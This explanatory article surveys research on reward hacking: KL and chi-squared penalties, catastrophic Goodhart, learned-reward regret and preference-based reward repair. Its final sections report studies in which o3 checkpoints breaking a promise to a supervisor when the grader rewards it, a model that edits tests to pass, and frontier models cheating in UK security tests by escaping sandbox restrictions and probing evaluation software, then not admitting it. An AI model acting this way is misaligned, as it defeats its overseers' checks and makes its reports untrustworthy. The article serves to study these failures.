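Developers of language models usually rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from a flawed proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as 1/x³ does. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

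The KL penalty for making a rare response common depends on the logarithm of the increase in its probability. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme errors are not rare enough for this to cost much. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ and the trained model raises it to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average score:

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t after training | KL divergence |
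|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The KL divergence tends to zero as t grows, and the same method works for any target in place of 10. With a normal distribution, by contrast, a KL divergence of 0.15 can raise the average score by at most 0.55 standard deviations. When the KL divergence is close to zero, the model behaves almost exactly as before, so the true returns hardly change if they are light-tailed. The average proxy return can therefore grow without limit while the true return stays about where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

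They also prove that if the true return has no upper limit, and the true return and the error are light-tailed and independent, weakening the penalty raises the expected true return without limit. The result depends on independence. In one of their examples, the true returns have a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses with true returns between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of true return, so the proxy looks unbiased. But only responses in that middle range have errors, so almost all of the very highest proxy scores belong to responses with a true return of at most 1.

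"Catastrophic Goodhart" examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama model looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

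If reward models are light-tailed, the fall that Gao and colleagues observed must come from some dependence between errors and true returns. Kwa and colleagues suggest that features that wrongly raise a score may also make responses worse, though they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's models. Capping the score, as some calibration methods do, prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a capped score misrepresents the goal if true returns are heavy-tailed, as profits from trading shares are.

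### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking a measure that goes with the goal there. For self-driving cars that help to regulate traffic, average speed is a sensible measure of short journeys if everyone drives normally. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the reference policy's. A positive correlation is a much looser requirement than unhackability, which forbids every reversal.

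Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true return of a policy π:

(gain in true return) / σ ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy return) / σ′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and returns are average rewards per visit. σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the reference policy's visits. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far π's visits depart from the reference policy's. It is the average, over π's visits, of π's share of visits to each state and action divided by the reference policy's share, minus 1.

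The formula follows from measuring both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. In these units, the proxy is r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving from the reference policy to π can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², which adds at most √(1 − r²)√χ² to the proxy gain. Subtracting this amount from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the limit.

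For example, suppose r is 0.8 and π visits half of what the reference policy visits, but twice as often. Then χ² is 1 and the penalty is 0.6. If the proxy return rises by 1 standard deviation, the true return must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² were 4, the penalty would be 1.2, and the true return could fall by as much as 0.25 for the same proxy gain.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence as a policy spends more time in situations the reference policy rarely visits. A policy that spends all its time in situations that make up 1% of the reference policy's visits has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a χ² of 99. If they make up 0.01%, the figures are 9.2 and 9,999. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million as the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out these policies, which a KL penalty allows.

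The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to the states a policy visits or to the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step incurs only a small penalty on actions, even though the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects the drift. For a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, the two penalties are equivalent.

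Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the agent without a penalty blocked the slip roads to keep motorway traffic moving freely. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the diabetes proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. In a small grid world, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. The language-model test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows median true returns over five runs (higher is better).

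| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
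| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The agent did worse than the reference policy every time without a penalty, and better every time with a χ² penalty on visits. For the language model, the χ² penalty had only a small advantage over the usual KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the last comparison for the language model because enough optimisation could exploit the larger reward model too.

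These results are for each penalty at its best strength, and a designer who cannot measure the true return would have to choose the strength another way. The theorem's recommended strength is σ′√(1 − r²), but calculating r also requires the true reward. The χ² penalty did work over a wider range of strengths.

A more basic objection is that the bound ties the agent to the reference policy. It can rule out reward hacking, but it does not guarantee improvement or cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows. In the pandemic simulation, the penalised agent improved only about a tenth as much as an agent trained on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that penalties of this kind depend on a reference policy that already performs well. If the reference policy is poor, an agent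 that stays close to it will also perform poorly, and outperforming it is a low standard.

### Low error on the data, high regret after training

A learned reward can be very accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the delivery robot circles in only one of every 1,000 recorded episodes. A reward model predicts the returns of all deliveries exactly but gives circling a return of 30 instead of 0, so its average error is only 0.03. An agent that maximises the learned return will always circle, and will earn a true return of 0 instead of the 12 it could have earned from a careful delivery.

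In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, the true return lost by following the learned reward. But for any fixed level of error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. In the robot's case, if all the error fell on circling, an average error below 0.012 would keep circling ranked below the careful delivery. If circling made up one episode in a million, the error would have to be a thousand times smaller. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems can remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

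A test score on held-out data therefore means little unless developers know how well the data cover the behaviour that training will produce. Developers who collect more data at random will rarely encounter the cases that matter. It is more efficient to train an agent on the proxy and ask people about what it does.

### Repairing a proxy with feedback

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this process. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction g for each step, so that the new reward is

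proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. People then compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and the method updates the correction using all the comparisons so far. The reference policy can be far from optimal because it only has to provide a useful contrast.

The comparisons alone don't determine the correction. Take the original bonus of 3 per step, which gives the robot proxy returns of 14 for the quick delivery, 24 for the careful delivery and 30 for circling. If a person prefers the careful delivery to circling, the method could either raise the careful delivery's return or lower circling's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that most proxy errors are overestimates, so they favour lowering. They choose g to minimise the sum of three terms:

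- the usual loss for predicting people's choices with the corrected reward;
- λ₁ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly;
- λ₂ times the average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory in pairs that it ranked wrongly.

Here g(τ) is the total correction along a trajectory. The second term discourages changes to the quick and careful deliveries when a person agrees with the proxy's ranking of the two. The third penalises lowering circling less than raising the careful delivery. A comparison with the careful delivery requires lowering circling by more than 6, and a comparison with the quick delivery by more than 16. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds, so the method can still learn a different correction if the proxy's errors are not overestimates.

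In tests that included known cases of reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed learning a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting a proxy. It also needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good policies. However, the researchers generated the comparisons from the true reward with the standard formula for noisy choices, so the tests did not include people who systematically misjudge trajectories. They also prove that a variant with extra exploration matches the regret bound of an earlier method, but only for small environments in which the true return is a weighted sum of known features.

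### When the environment changes

Two rewards can agree exactly in the training environment but differ widely in another. Suppose the robot's lift works half the time in training. The true reward for taking it is 12 if it works and 0 if it breaks down, for an average of 6. A learned reward that gives −64 if the lift works and 76 if it breaks down has the same average. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both rewards, and the STARC distance between them is zero. If the robot then moves to a building where the lift works 90% of the time, the true average rises to 10.8, but the learned one falls to −50.

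The designer could have reached any other number by choosing outcome rewards that satisfy one equation for the old building and one for the new. Theorem 4.2 in Skalse and colleagues' paper on partial identifiability generalises this. For any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities and any function L(s, a), there is a second reward with the same expected value as the true reward for every action in the first environment. In the second environment, its expected value is L(s, a) for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

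The theorem applies to methods that infer a reward only from policies or action values, such as learning from an expert's demonstrations. Such data cannot distinguish the two rewards for the lift. Noisy comparisons of individual trajectories can, because people would see both outcomes and prefer the one in which the lift works. But even unlimited comparisons leave the reward undetermined for steps that are impossible in training but might occur elsewhere. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state, because the learner can't shift reward between outcomes if it depends only on the current state and action.

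Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because its formula contains no transition probabilities. A designer who adds a shaping term to a trusted reward can keep that term in the new building, no matter how often the lift works there, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

### Evidence from trained models

A language model can also learn to pursue the proxy itself. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what they intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about their grader. They used four checkpoints (saved stages) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training.

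Researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of fictional documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain way of writing code and users or company leaders who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in the copies' behaviour showed whose preference the model followed. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints followed the grader more than the earlier ones. The balance between users and company leaders changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later models were not simply better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

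In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leaders want honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests for its code. On short programming tasks, this version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

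The study shows that a model's behaviour can come to depend on its beliefs about the proxy. It does not measure how well the rewards in o3's training agreed with OpenAI's aims, or show that a closer match would have prevented the effect. Even if the grader had been right every time, training could not have penalised a model for pursuing the grader's approval. The evidence on the trend also comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the fictional documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

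Tests of cheating measure behaviour more directly but show less about its cause. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In its cybersecurity tests, models must find a hidden "flag" within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. The institute found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Asking a model whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor way to correct a proxy that checks only for the flag.

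The models also cheated in different ways. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models got around the restrictions of the sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in. Models also probed the evaluation software to extract answers.

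One would expect a model to cheat if it learned to maximise a checkable result instead of the goal behind it. But a model might also cheat because it misunderstood the rules, which the institute considers a possible reason why some models described their shortcuts as allowed. The Decoder reports that the institute believes cheating depends substantially on training techniques, including alignment training, and not just on capability. The different methods of the two model families are consistent with this, but they do not isolate the effect of the reward, which would require comparing models that differ only in the reward used to train them.
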